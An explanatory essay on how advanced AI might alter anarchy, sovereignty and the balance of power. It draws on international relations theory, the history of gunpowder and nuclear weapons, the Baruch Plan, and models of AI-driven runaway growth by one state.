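# How advanced AI could change anarchy, sovereignty and the balance of power among states

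## What do anarchy, sovereignty and the balance of power mean?

International relations is the branch of political science that studies why states fight, form alliances, trade and sign treaties. Most of its theories assume that no authority stands above states, that each state governs its own territory, and that if one state grows too strong, others act to check it. The nuclear age added the premise that nobody can conquer a nuclear-armed state without suffering retaliation that would make the conquest worthless.

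Some researchers argue that very capable artificial intelligence could overturn one or more of these premises. A country far ahead in AI might outgrow its rivals before they could respond, or find a way to disarm them. A company might gain powers that only governments have held. Other scholars expect states to adopt AI as they adopted railways and aircraft, and to keep competing much as before. The dispute is hard to follow without definitions, because scholars in the field use "anarchy" and "sovereignty" differently from most people.

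### Anarchy and balancing

Anarchy here means the absence of any authority above states that can settle disputes and enforce rules. It does not mean chaos. A householder whose neighbour seizes her garden can go to court, and the police will enforce the judgment. A government can complain to the United Nations if a neighbouring state seizes one of its provinces, but the UN has no police force able to evict a great power. The opposite of anarchy is hierarchy, a relation in which one actor has the power or right to command others, as happens inside every functioning state.

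The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz made anarchy central to the study of international relations with *Theory of International Politics* (1979). By Jack Donnelly's count, the word appeared an average of 6.9 times in international relations books published before that year and 35.5 times in later ones. Waltz wanted to explain why states with very different governments and religions keep behaving alike. He answered that they are all part of the same political structure, and he described a structure by three features.

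Waltz defined the structure of a political system by three features. The first is the *ordering principle*, which is hierarchy if some units command and others obey, and anarchy if not. The second is the *differentiation of units*, meaning whether different units do different jobs. Inside a country the courts judge, the army defends and the treasury taxes, and each relies on the rest. Under anarchy no state can safely leave its defence to another, so each has to tax, police and arm for itself. Some states do these jobs far better than others, but all have the same jobs to do, so Waltz thought the analysis could leave out differentiation for as long as anarchy lasts. The third feature is the *distribution of capabilities*, or how much power each state has relative to the others. A system with two great powers is bipolar, and one with three or more is multipolar. Waltz held that bipolar systems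 are more stable.

In Waltz's account, nearly all of diplomatic history consists of changes in the distribution of capabilities. A change in the ordering principle would end international politics as he understood it. Donnelly (2023), in *The Tripartite Conception of Structure*, argues that the three-part scheme, which scholars still largely take for granted, is neither accurate nor fruitful. The European Union fits the scheme awkwardly, because its members have no common government yet accept the rulings of a common court. The scheme is still useful for roughly sorting claims about AI, because it separates "one state will become much stronger" from "states will acquire a ruler", which writers on the subject can easily confuse.

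Waltz derives the balance of power from anarchy with very few assumptions. He assumes that states want at least to survive. Nobody will reliably rescue them, so each must look after itself, which realists call self-help. The strongest state is the one best able to destroy the others, whatever its present intentions, so the others have reason to arm or to ally against it. Political scientists call both responses balancing. A government that ignores the danger risks losing territory or independence, and the states that survive copy what worked. Balances of power, in which no state can dominate all the others, therefore keep forming even if no government aims for one, much as a market reaches a price that no seller planned.

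The derivation also requires that the weaker states have time to respond and enough combined capability to match the leader. Waltz had little reason to question either condition in 1979. If either fails, states still want to survive, but it does not follow that they will balance.

States have not always balanced one another's power. In *War and Change in World Politics*, Gilpin (1981) sorts past international systems into those dominated by one empire, those divided between two powers, and those in which three or more states checked one another. He judges that the imperial form was the most common until modern times. His classic example of a working balance is Europe from the Treaty of Westphalia in 1648 to the outbreak of war in 1914, a fairly short period on one continent. If AI let one state dominate the others, there would therefore be regional precedents, but dominance on a global scale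 would be new.

### How much power do states want?

In Waltz's theory, a state that is reasonably safe may stop seeking more power, because seeking more will frighten other states into combining against it. John Mearsheimer, of the University of Chicago, thinks this is too hopeful. Mearsheimer (2019) illustrates his view with a memory of second grade, when he daydreamed of being the toughest boy in the schoolyard. He had little wish to bully anyone but wanted to be safe when Sister Camilla was not there to keep order, and he concluded that the best way to be secure under anarchy "is to maximize relative power".

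The mature version of Mearsheimer's theory, which he calls offensive realism, appeared in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). It has five assumptions: great powers are the main actors and live under anarchy, all of them have some ability to attack, none can be certain of another's intentions, survival is their first goal, and their leaders act rationally. Mearsheimer reasons that a state cannot know who will turn on it in twenty years and has no higher authority to call for help, which he calls the "911 problem". It should therefore become so strong that nobody dares to attack it. The ideal position is hegemony, or domination of the system. *The Best Defense*, a review in The National Interest, uses the economist Herbert Simon's term "satisfice" to contrast the two schools. Defensive realists like Waltz believe that states satisfice, stopping when they have enough, while offensive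 realists believe that they maximise.

Mearsheimer argues that no state is likely to achieve global hegemony, and so "the world is condemned to perpetual great-power competition", as quoted in a VQR review. His forecast of endless competition therefore depends on a factual judgement about what is militarily possible. If AI made global hegemony attainable, the same account of what states want would predict a race to achieve it.

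Critics doubt that Mearsheimer's assumptions lead to the wants he attributes to states. Snyder, in *Mearsheimer's World*, praises the theory as a major advance but finds its pessimism not fully justified, partly because Mearsheimer neglects so much besides the competition for power and security. Slenzok, in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, argues that the assumptions about uncertainty, survival and rationality are either untenable or too weak to support the conclusion, and that Mearsheimer treats national survival as worth any sacrifice without saying so.

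This seems right, and Gilpin's older theory avoids the problem. In his account, a state chooses a combination of security and welfare much as a household chooses between goods, and it changes that combination when relative costs change or when it grows richer. On this view, a military invention that makes conquest much cheaper will encourage conquest. Offensive realists assume ambition from the start, but Gilpin treats it as depending on what it costs, so the effect of a new technology has to be investigated.

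### The security dilemma and the second strike

Even states that want only safety can end up in an arms race, because the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. This is called the security dilemma. Suppose one government fears attack and buys missiles to deter it. Its neighbour can't be sure the missiles are for defence. As a student guide from Oxford University Press notes, a defensive doctrine can look like an offensive threat. The neighbour buys missiles too, which confirms the first government's fear, and both end up poorer and no safer. The dilemma is worst where the same weapons serve for attack and defence and where attacking is easier than defending. It is mild where each side can see that the other has bought only fortifications.

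Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. It depends on how many weapons survive, so nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines and move launchers around by road. If a country has 200 separately hidden weapons and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each, ten survive on average. If those chances are independent, the probability that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 200, or roughly 1 in 28,500, which is far too small for a government to risk its cities on. When both sides have a secure second strike, neither gains by firing first. The security dilemma also eases, since a country that can always retaliate does not need to match every tank its rival builds. But the probability that no weapons survive can be much higher if the chances are not independent, for example if a single discovery exposes every submarine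 at once.

### Other readings of anarchy

Liberal institutionalists, whose standard text is Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984), agree with realists that states live under anarchy. But they see the main obstacle to cooperation as a kind of market failure, in which both sides would gain from a deal and neither has the information or assurance to make it. Institutions such as trade bodies and inspectorates can supply some of both, so cooperation can last without a world government.

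Constructivists study how shared ideas shape what states want and whom they fear. Alexander Wendt wrote that "anarchy is what states make of it". He argues that self-help comes from how states have treated one another rather than from the lack of a ruler alone, so different conduct could produce a different kind of anarchy. He later argued that a world state would eventually emerge.

Hedley Bull, the leading figure of the English School, argued in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) that states without a common ruler can still form a society, with shared rules about diplomacy, treaties and war. Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, explains that writers in this tradition treat sovereignty as one of those rules, a norm that determines who counts as an actor in international politics and what an actor may do, whereas realists and institutionalists take sovereign states as given.

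### Four kinds of sovereignty

In the broad sense, sovereignty is a state's recognised and effective authority over its territory, with no superior at home or abroad. Stephen Krasner, a political scientist at Stanford, found that people use the word to mean four different things.

*International legal sovereignty* means that other states recognize a territory as independent and able to make treaties. The members of the European Union exercised it when they created the European Court of Justice by treaty.

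*Vattelian sovereignty*, named after the eighteenth-century Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel, is freedom from outside authority, in law and in fact. The states of eastern Europe lacked it during the Cold War because the Soviet Union intervened deeply in their domestic institutions, although other governments still recognised them.

*Domestic sovereignty* is authority that is accepted and effective within a state's borders. Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, lacked it during the 1990s but remained a recognised state throughout.

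*Interdependence sovereignty* is a government's control over what crosses its border, including goods, money, people, ideas and disease. A government loses some of this control when international capital flows make its monetary policy ineffective.

A state can have any of these without the others. Somalia in the late 1990s could not regulate its borders, yet it kept its Vattelian sovereignty so long as no outsider tried to run its institutions. The members of the European Union have used their legal sovereignty to give up part of their Vattelian sovereignty voluntarily. So no one can check the claim that "AI erodes sovereignty" without knowing which kind of sovereignty is meant. A government that cannot keep foreign AI services out of its territory has a problem of control, which is less serious than the problem of authority it would have if a foreign supplier could dictate its policy.

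Krasner shows that the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, had almost nothing to do with a state's right to be free from outside interference, although popular accounts date the sovereign state to it. Vattel and the philosopher Christian Wolff stated that principle only in the later eighteenth century. The Latin American states, then among the weakest, championed it during the nineteenth, and the United States did not formally accept it until the 1930s.

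Rulers have broken the principle ever since, and Krasner sorts the breaches into four types. In a *convention*, a government opens its domestic conduct to outside scrutiny whatever others do, as with human rights accords. In a *contract*, it gives up some autonomy on condition that the other parties do what they agreed to. In *coercion*, it faces credible threats but might still resist. In *imposition*, it has no choice, as when the Soviet Union installed communist regimes after the Second World War. Krasner argues in *Sovereignty* that rulers break the principle because they want to stay in power and care much less about abstract principles. He calls the result organised hypocrisy, meaning that the norm persists even though rulers keep violating it.

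States' sovereignty has always been violated, so further violations would not be enough to show that AI will end it. The stronger claim would be that autonomy has become so rare, or so hollow, that theories built on it no longer work. Individual states have lost their autonomy to this degree. After Soviet forces crushed the Prague Spring of 1968, institutions and personnel that Moscow had imposed determined Czechoslovakia's policy. Krasner points out that realists cannot explain how such a state behaves, because they explain conduct by the outside pressures on an autonomous government, and such a state does not have one.

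### The AI terms

Four terms from the debate about AI need equally firm definitions.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability caused by AI doing AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good published the idea in 1965. Better systems would find improvements faster, and those improvements would yield still better systems. The process would accelerate unless the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than the systems' ability to find them. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the phrase in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

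Superintelligence, the intelligence explosion and decisive strategic advantage are hypothetical. AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, which an intelligence explosion would require, but they could continue to do so for years without causing one. Whether the best systems of 2026 qualify as AGI depends on which tasks one counts and how reliably a system has to perform them, so people who agree on every test result can still disagree about the label.

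These developments also need not occur together. Superintelligence might arrive slowly, without an explosion, and in several countries at about the same time, so that no one necessarily gains a decisive advantage. A state might conceivably gain one from systems well short of superintelligence if they were good at the right military tasks. Of the four terms, only decisive strategic advantage is about relations between states, and it is by far the most politically demanding. Gilpin remarks that no state has ever completely controlled an international system, and that even totalitarian governments have never completely controlled their own societies.

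### Three kinds of change

Gilpin offers a way to tell whether AI would alter one of the premises or only have effects within it. He argued that the fundamental nature of international relations had not changed over the millennia, so he had to define fundamental change with some care. He defines an international system by its actors, their regular dealings with one another, and the form of control over them. He distinguishes a type of change for each, though his names for the three types are easy to confuse.

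| Gilpin's term | What changes | Historical case | A possible AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction change | How the actors deal with one another | New alliances; shifts in where economic activity takes place | Alliances over the supply of computing hardware; faster diplomatic crises |
| Systemic change | Who governs the system, and by what rules | A rising power replaces a declining dominant one | The leading AI power displaces the dominant state and rewrites the rules |
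| Systems change | What kind of actor matters most | The decline of the Greek city-states; the emergence of European nation-states | Companies, AI systems or a single world government take the place of states |

An interaction change leaves anarchy, sovereignty and the balance of power in place. AI could transform diplomacy, espionage and the conduct of war and still cause only this kind of change. Systemic change is also compatible with anarchy. Dominant powers have come and gone many times while states continued to have no ruler above them, and the same would be true if AI brought about a change of leader. Such a change might well suspend the balance of power, since other states could not balance a sufficiently strong leader, but anarchy would remain. Only systems change would change anarchy and sovereignty themselves.

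A decisive strategic advantage could count as either systemic or systems change. If its holder only got its way in most disputes, that would be extreme systemic change. If it appointed other countries' governments and wrote their laws, those countries would have lost their Vattelian sovereignty, and the world would have moved from anarchy towards hierarchy, even if they all remained members of the United Nations. The scheme has no separate category for nuclear deterrence. If a state lost its ability to launch a second strike, the distribution of capabilities would change, and how deep the change went would depend on what its rival then chose to do.

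Gilpin admits that the categories blur. He gives the example of German unification in 1871, which was an interaction change for Europe as a whole, a systemic change for central Europe, and a systems change for the German states, which lost their separate existence. Smaller changes can also prepare the way for larger ones, so a new alliance or a move of industry may turn out to have been the first stage of a change in who governs the system. Most adjustment between states is gradual, but Gilpin thinks a contest over who governs the system usually ends in a war among the leading powers. Observers can detect a growing mismatch between who runs the system and who holds the underlying power, but he does not believe anyone can predict how it will end.

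## Did earlier technologies change the state system?

The deepest kind of change Gilpin describes, in which one type of political actor replaces another, has happened before. Some historians argue that gunpowder caused it in Europe by breaking the feudal order and leaving large territorial states in its place. In the 1950s, several thinkers expected nuclear weapons to end the territorial state in turn. The claim about gunpowder is about half right, but the territorial state has so far survived nuclear weapons.

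### Gunpowder

A medieval lord behind high stone walls could defy his king for months, because the king's army usually had to starve him out. By the middle of the fifteenth century, siege guns could bring such walls down in days or weeks, and kings could afford these guns while most lords could not. Italian engineers then designed low, thick walls with angled bastions. These could withstand cannon but were very expensive to build, and attackers needed much bigger armies to surround them. Geoffrey Parker's *The Military Revolution* (1988) links these fortresses to the growth of European armies. Both the guns and the new fortresses favoured rulers who could tax a large territory, which required officials, records and courts.

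The political scientist Hendrik Spruyt disputes this in *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994). French kings had begun to build a territorial state by about 1300, before cannon mattered much. The growth of trade had produced other successors to feudalism, including the Italian city-states and the Hanseatic League of northern trading towns. They were rich and could fight wars; the League defeated Denmark in 1370. Spruyt thinks territorial states won because a king with final authority could standardise coinage, weights and law, and could commit his whole realm to a treaty. Nobody could bind all the Hanseatic towns, so foreign rulers preferred to deal with other kings.

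The two accounts are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Gunpowder made it more expensive for states to stay independent, and institutions largely determined which of them could raise the money. The Dutch Republic was small, but its trade and cheap credit paid for armies that held off Spain. The process also took centuries, which gave rulers time to copy one another. Gunpowder helped to change the units that made up the system, but the states that survived still had no ruler above them, so the system stayed anarchic.

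### Herz and the end of the territorial state

John Herz, a German-born American political scientist, modeled his argument on the gunpowder story. He reasoned that people give their loyalty to whatever unit can protect them. Once cannon could breach castle walls, that unit became the state, with a ring of frontier fortresses that he called a hard shell. In *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957), Herz argued that blockade, propaganda and bombers had already pierced the shell and that nuclear weapons had destroyed it, leaving even the strongest government unable to keep its cities safe. In *International Politics in the Atomic Age* (1959), he argued that the structure of international relations had itself changed.

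Nine years later, Herz (1968) returned to the subject in *The Territorial State Revisited*, and the journal's editors remarked that he "handsomely retracts" some of his earlier ideas. He now saw signs of a "new territoriality": the nuclear powers were deterring one another, former colonies had become nation-states that their people wanted, and popular resistance could make conquest ruinous even for a superpower.

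His analogy was flawed because a king who battered down a castle could govern the land around it, while a government that destroys a city with a nuclear weapon has nothing left there to govern. It may also lose its own cities in return. States could no longer shield their territory, but they found that they could protect it by threatening retaliation. They also kept running courts, schools and pensions, and nobody else had proposed to take over that work.

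### The case for world government

Other realists shared Herz's alarm. Campbell Craig's *Glimmer of a New Leviathan* (2003) follows Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau as they struggled with the implications of the bomb. Realists had taught that war recurs under anarchy, so if the next great war would destroy everyone who fought it, anarchy looked fatal. Morgenthau came to believe that survival required a world state, though he saw no way to create one under existing conditions.

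If the chance of nuclear war were 1 percent every year, the chance of at least one such war in a century would be about 63 percent (1 − 0.99^100). At a tenth of that annual risk, it would be under 10 percent. The case for world government therefore depends heavily on how dangerous each year of anarchy is, and on whether a world government could be established without a war or tyranny worse than that danger.

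### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 governments negotiated over a narrower scheme, a world authority for atomic energy alone. A panel under the American administrator David Lilienthal, with J. Robert Oppenheimer as its physicist, designed it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the panel did not believe inspectors could stop states from using peaceful programmes to make weapons. The panel wanted a United Nations body to own all the uranium and other fissionable raw material and to run every dangerous plant. The plants would be spread across several countries so that no one state would be left holding them all if the scheme collapsed.

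President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, and Baruch made it stricter. In his speech of 14 June (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no great-power veto to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then consider controls.

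The order of the steps was a serious obstacle. Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet resources at the outset, which would have exposed Soviet secrets while the Americans kept their bombs and could still walk away. Gromyko wanted the Americans to give up their bombs and trust Moscow to accept controls later. Each government was asking the other to take an irreversible step in return for a promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a state cannot credibly make a promise that it will later have reason to break.

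Ownership was as divisive, because the Soviet government would have had to admit foreign officials with real authority over its industry. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, Wu (1972) points to Moscow's long-standing fear of intrusion and its worry that such officials would find targets for an attack. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policy "without any interference or control from the outside", according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Most members of the United Nations also leaned towards Washington, so Moscow would have seen a body without a veto as an American one.

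Baruch and Gromyko argued most publicly about the veto, which was probably the least important issue between them. The only serious sanction against a great power that broke the treaty was war, and a Security Council veto could not stop the other powers from fighting. Dean Acheson, whose State Department committee had endorsed the original design, made this objection at the time.

By then neither government had much interest in the talks succeeding. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway quotes Gromyko as saying forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. The Americans had sent most of their soldiers home and were relying on the bomb to offset the Soviet army. They tested two more bombs at Bikini atoll within weeks of Baruch's speech. At the end of December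 the UN's atomic energy commission approved his proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no practical effect because the Soviet Union could veto the proposals in the Security Council, and the talks petered out by 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure overdetermined, and better drafting probably would not have saved it. This is a single case, and historians know less about Soviet decisions than American ones, but it counts against the hope that fear of annihilation alone will persuade governments to accept a higher authority. The planners also misjudged the technology. They hoped to "denature" reactor fuel to make it hard to use in a bomb, but this never worked as they expected. Lilienthal later conceded that atomic energy had not become what he and other experts foresaw, as Zaidi recounts in *Technological Internationalism and World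 Order*.

### Why the American monopoly did not become world rule

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. It did not use them to take control of the world, and for much of that time it could not have.

In January 1946 American planners drafted a war plan that assumed 196 bombs, when the country had about seven. The size of the stockpile was so secret that Truman was visibly shocked when he learned it in 1947, Zaidi and Dafoe report. The stockpile did not pass 100 until 1949. That May a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee did not expect this to force a surrender or to stop the Soviet army from overrunning western Europe.

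Politics also limited what the United States could do with its atomic monopoly. Bombers could wreck a country, but governing it would have taken occupying troops, and American voters wanted their soldiers home. The monopoly also gave Washington little leverage in ordinary disputes, since few people believed it would destroy a city over a treaty clause. Wu judges that the bomb was too powerful to be usable for this purpose. Stalin blockaded Berlin in 1948 and the Communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949, both before any rival had a usable atomic arsenal. American officials also thought a Soviet bomb was many years away, so they felt little urgency.

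Moral objections are harder to weigh. Some Americans called for preventive war, an attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Truman regarded the bomb as a weapon for killing civilians and would not treat it as ordinary artillery. In 1949 senior admirals told Congress that an "atomic blitz" was immoral, but they were competing with the air force for money, so their testimony is weak evidence.

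Military weakness is enough to explain American restraint in the first years. Political and moral reasons must explain more of that restraint as the stockpile grew. Because the United States never had a decisive strategic advantage, the episode is poor evidence about how a state with one would behave.

### Did nuclear weapons change anarchy?

Waltz thought that nuclear weapons had transformed how states behave but not the structure of the international system, a distinction he made most plainly in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000). A state with a secure second-strike capability is more cautious about war, but it still provides for its own defence and has no government above it. In Gilpin's terms, the bomb produced a very large interaction change.

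Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Bounding Power* (2007) that anarchy is tolerable only while the parties cannot easily destroy one another. People who live within easy killing distance need a common government, and new weapons keep extending that distance. Gunpowder made small independent units insecure, and nuclear missiles have done the same to continent-sized states. Deudney wants states to bind one another through mutual restraints, above all on their nuclear forces, rather than put everybody under one ruler.

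Waltz and Deudney could both be right, because they answer different questions. Anarchy may have survived and also have become unsafe. They do disagree about how reliable deterrence is, and the historical record offers only limited evidence on that. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have faced each other with nuclear weapons for 77 years without a nuclear war. If the risk had been 5 percent every year, the chance of avoiding war for that long would have been about 2 percent, so a constant risk that high looks unlikely. At 1 percent a year, which is the 63 percent risk per century worked out earlier, the chance would have been about 46 percent, so the record cannot distinguish that level of risk from a safe system.

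### Where technology enters the theory

In Waltz's theory, the obvious way for an invention to matter is by changing the distribution of capabilities. A new weapon makes its owner stronger, and other states respond. Barry Buzan and Richard Little, writing with Charles Jones in *The Logic of Anarchy* (1993), think this leaves out a property of the whole system, which they call interaction capacity. It covers how far, how fast and how cheaply people can move goods, armies and information, and the shared organisations that help them do it.

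Ancient Rome and Han China were both enormously powerful, but neither balanced against the other because neither could send an army across Asia. Their relative strength therefore does not explain how they behaved towards each other. Steamships and telegraphs later brought distant states into a single system, regardless of which state had the most ships.

The same invention can change both the balance of power and the conditions all states live under. In 1945 only the United States had the atomic bomb. Once both superpowers had missiles that could cross an ocean in half an hour, all governments lived with mutual vulnerability. AI could have either effect. A secret system that helps one country design better weapons would change the balance of power. Cheap translation, forecasting and surveillance in every foreign ministry would change how all states deal with one another, but might leave their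 ranking much the same.

### How AI compares

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. According to these works, the two technologies are alike in that both came out of basic science, have civilian and military uses, could cause harm on a vast scale, and set great powers competing. AI secrets may also leak, as secrets from the wartime bomb project did. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz covers, infers from Soviet spying that even very strict security would leave rivals close behind.

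The differences between AI and nuclear technology are at least as important. Governments owned nuclear technology from the beginning, whereas private companies do most AI development. AI also has uses throughout the economy, so the history of gunpowder, at least as Spruyt tells it, may be a better guide. On that account, the states that gain most could be those whose institutions can put the technology to use, even if others invented it. Controls on AI would also be harder to design, because software is easier to copy than uranium and harder to detect. The diplomats of 1946 had seen photographs of Hiroshima and agreed that nuclear weapons were dangerous, but several of the works that Hatz reviewed find no comparable agreement about the dangers of AI.

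Zaidi and Dafoe note that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can be sure of retaliating, but they see no obvious point at which the value of AI would do so. This levelling off meant that a superpower could survive having fewer warheads than its rival, although both built thousands more than they needed. If the value of AI does not level off, the state in second place has much more reason to be afraid, especially if AI could also expose the hidden weapons on which retaliation depends.

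## Could AI shift power faster than states can balance it?

Waltz's balance of power forms only if the weaker states have time to respond. They have to notice that one state is pulling ahead, agree that this threatens them, and then build weapons or find allies. The relative strength of great powers has usually shifted over decades, which gave weaker states enough time, but AI might let one state grow much faster.

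### How long balancing takes

Governments may find it hard to see a rival gaining power through AI. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, points out that they can watch a rival build an aircraft carrier but cannot easily measure its progress in AI, so they will tend to assume the worst. That might make them respond early. But according to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a mathematical model of AI's contribution to AI research, the research can start to amplify itself before it visibly accelerates. Governments that waited for visible proof would then respond late.

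Threatened states are slow to form alliances because each hopes that another will resist the threat. Germany became the strongest power in continental Europe in 1871, yet France and Russia did not complete an alliance against it until 1894, partly because Bismarck had worked to keep them apart. Western states founded NATO only four years after the Second World War, but Soviet troops were already in the middle of Europe.

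Weapons take about as long to develop and learn to use. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after Stalin began a crash programme, and it had help from spies. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the US Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready for combat in 2015. Horowitz wrote in 2018 that the Chinese navy had worked on carrier operations for two decades and was only starting to become competent. A serious response has therefore tended to take four to twenty years. AI could shorten the design work, but crews would still need training and parliaments would still have to approve the money.

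### A worked example

Suppose power is measured by economic output, and one state produces 25 percent of the world's output. Suppose also that its output grows 30 percent a year while the rest of the world's grows 3 percent. The state's output starts at a third of the rest of the world's, and that ratio rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, each year. The state reaches half of world output when the ratio has tripled to 1, which takes ln 3 / ln(1.30/1.03), or about 4.7 years.

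| Leader's growth per year | Everyone else's growth | Years until leader has half of world output | Years until it has 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 16.7 | 50 |
| 30% | 3% | 4.7 | 14 |
| 30% | 20% | 13.7 | 41 |

China's economy grew at close to 10 percent a year for three decades after 1978. If a leading state grew at that rate, other states would have almost 17 years to balance against it, which is enough for most of the responses above. At 30 percent, which no large economy has ever sustained, they would have about as long as the Soviet Union under Stalin took to build its first atomic bomb.

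Using half of world output as the threshold also favors the coalition, because it assumes that every other state joins. If states with only half of the remaining output joined, the leader would overtake the coalition in 1.7 years at 30 percent growth and in about six years at 10 percent.

This calculation leaves out several things. Greater output does not always bring greater power. By common estimates, the Chinese economy was several times the size of Britain's when Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42. A poorer state with nuclear weapons might deter a far richer one, and a state that saw itself falling behind might attack before it was too late. The biggest omission is whether, and how soon, others could copy what the leader does. If the rest of the world also learned to grow at 30 percent after two years, the leader's share would stop rising at about 35 percent.

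### The case for runaway growth

Tom Davidson argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that a leading country might move permanently ahead of the others. The essay, which he calls speculative, was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. He asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

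When two countries' economies grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio of their sizes stays constant. Davidson thinks AGI would end this pattern once machines could also do physical work, because a country could then use its output to build more machine workers. Those workers would produce more output, and the growth rate would climb. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

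In the equation he uses, Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose one bloc has 60 percent of world output and starts out growing at 6 percent a year, while the rest of the world has 40 percent and starts at 4 percent. The larger bloc's share rises to 69 percent after ten years, 86 percent after fifteen and 93 percent after sixteen. Under the equation, its output becomes infinite before the end of the seventeenth year. No real economy could follow the curve that far, and the larger bloc's final share would depend heavily on when growth slowed.

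Trade complicates this. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output, and if all other countries traded freely, they would form a larger economy and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output at the start to outgrow the rest. Forethought describes two ways the United States could reach that share. It could lead in AI and see its share jump, as Britain's rose eightfold during the industrial revolution; a comparable jump would take the United States to about 70 percent. Or it could act together with its allies, since their combined output is already more than half of the world's. The British precedent is weak, because the rise took generations and Britain at its peak still produced only about a tenth of world output.

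Even a leading state would depend on trade, because no country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the United States could not quickly replace it. Davidson replies that even if a sudden end to trade cut every country's output by two thirds, a leader that had produced more than half of the world's output would still do so. It could accept the loss, cut its trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get favourable terms.

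Davidson takes copying more seriously. Followers can imitate what a leader had to discover, which is how Japan and later China grew so fast. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced its reasoning model o1, the announcement alone made similar systems easier to build. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so American companies would earn the most by selling AI that tells, say, German workers how to build robots in German factories. Washington would have to forbid those sales to stop the technology from spreading. Davidson concludes that a leader probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to block copying. He thinks a US-led bloc hostile to authoritarian states, or a small group that had seized power in a coup, might make that effort.

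A commenter on the essay's forum version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, expects copying to stop on its own, because once AI systems do the research, no human researchers will be left to leak secrets and no human spy can join the team. On this view, even a small country could outgrow everyone if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked or embargoed it. But in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, improvements that organisations share with one another can make AI research as a whole self-amplifying, even when no single organisation's research would be on its own. If research works like that, a state that cut itself off to protect its secrets might stall its own acceleration.

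A country could also make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the solar system while it was ahead could keep its advantage after others had matched its technology. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of world output could claim much more than 60 percent of the solar system's resources.

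The essay also considers a single company that acquires $1 trillion of machinery able to double itself every month. After nine months, the company would have $512 trillion of machinery, more than the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital in the rest of the world. Davidson expected capital to take closer to a year to double soon after AGI, in which case the same growth would take nine years. He later added that more capable systems could make the faster pace plausible.

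### Why a lead might not last

Horowitz is more sceptical. He expects military innovations to spread quickly when they cost little money and adopting them doesn't disrupt the organisation much. The British navy had the first aircraft carriers in 1918, but its admirals had made their careers in battleships and wanted carriers mainly to launch spotter planes. The Japanese and American navies realised that carriers could serve as floating airfields. By this reasoning, whoever uses an invention well gains more than the inventor, and the leading military power often has the most trouble changing.

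Horowitz sketches two futures for AI. If military systems grow out of commercial ones, many countries will obtain them and being first will bring little advantage. If the important systems are purely military, such as software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed, they will spread more slowly and the United States, China and Russia will pull further ahead of other countries. Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, which performs one kind of task. He also says that no country seems likely to get so far ahead in AGI that it can secure its position before others catch up, but this is the central point in dispute and he argues for it only briefly.

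In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studies slower shifts in economic power and the role of general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that are used across the whole economy. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy because it trained large numbers of ordinary engineers and spread machine tools through its industries. Such changes take decades. Electric motors supplied about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and about half by 1920.

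Unlike electricity, which needed human engineers to install it, a sufficiently capable AI might do much of its own installation. Companies have so far reported little sign of this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three, which is far below growth of 30 percent a year.

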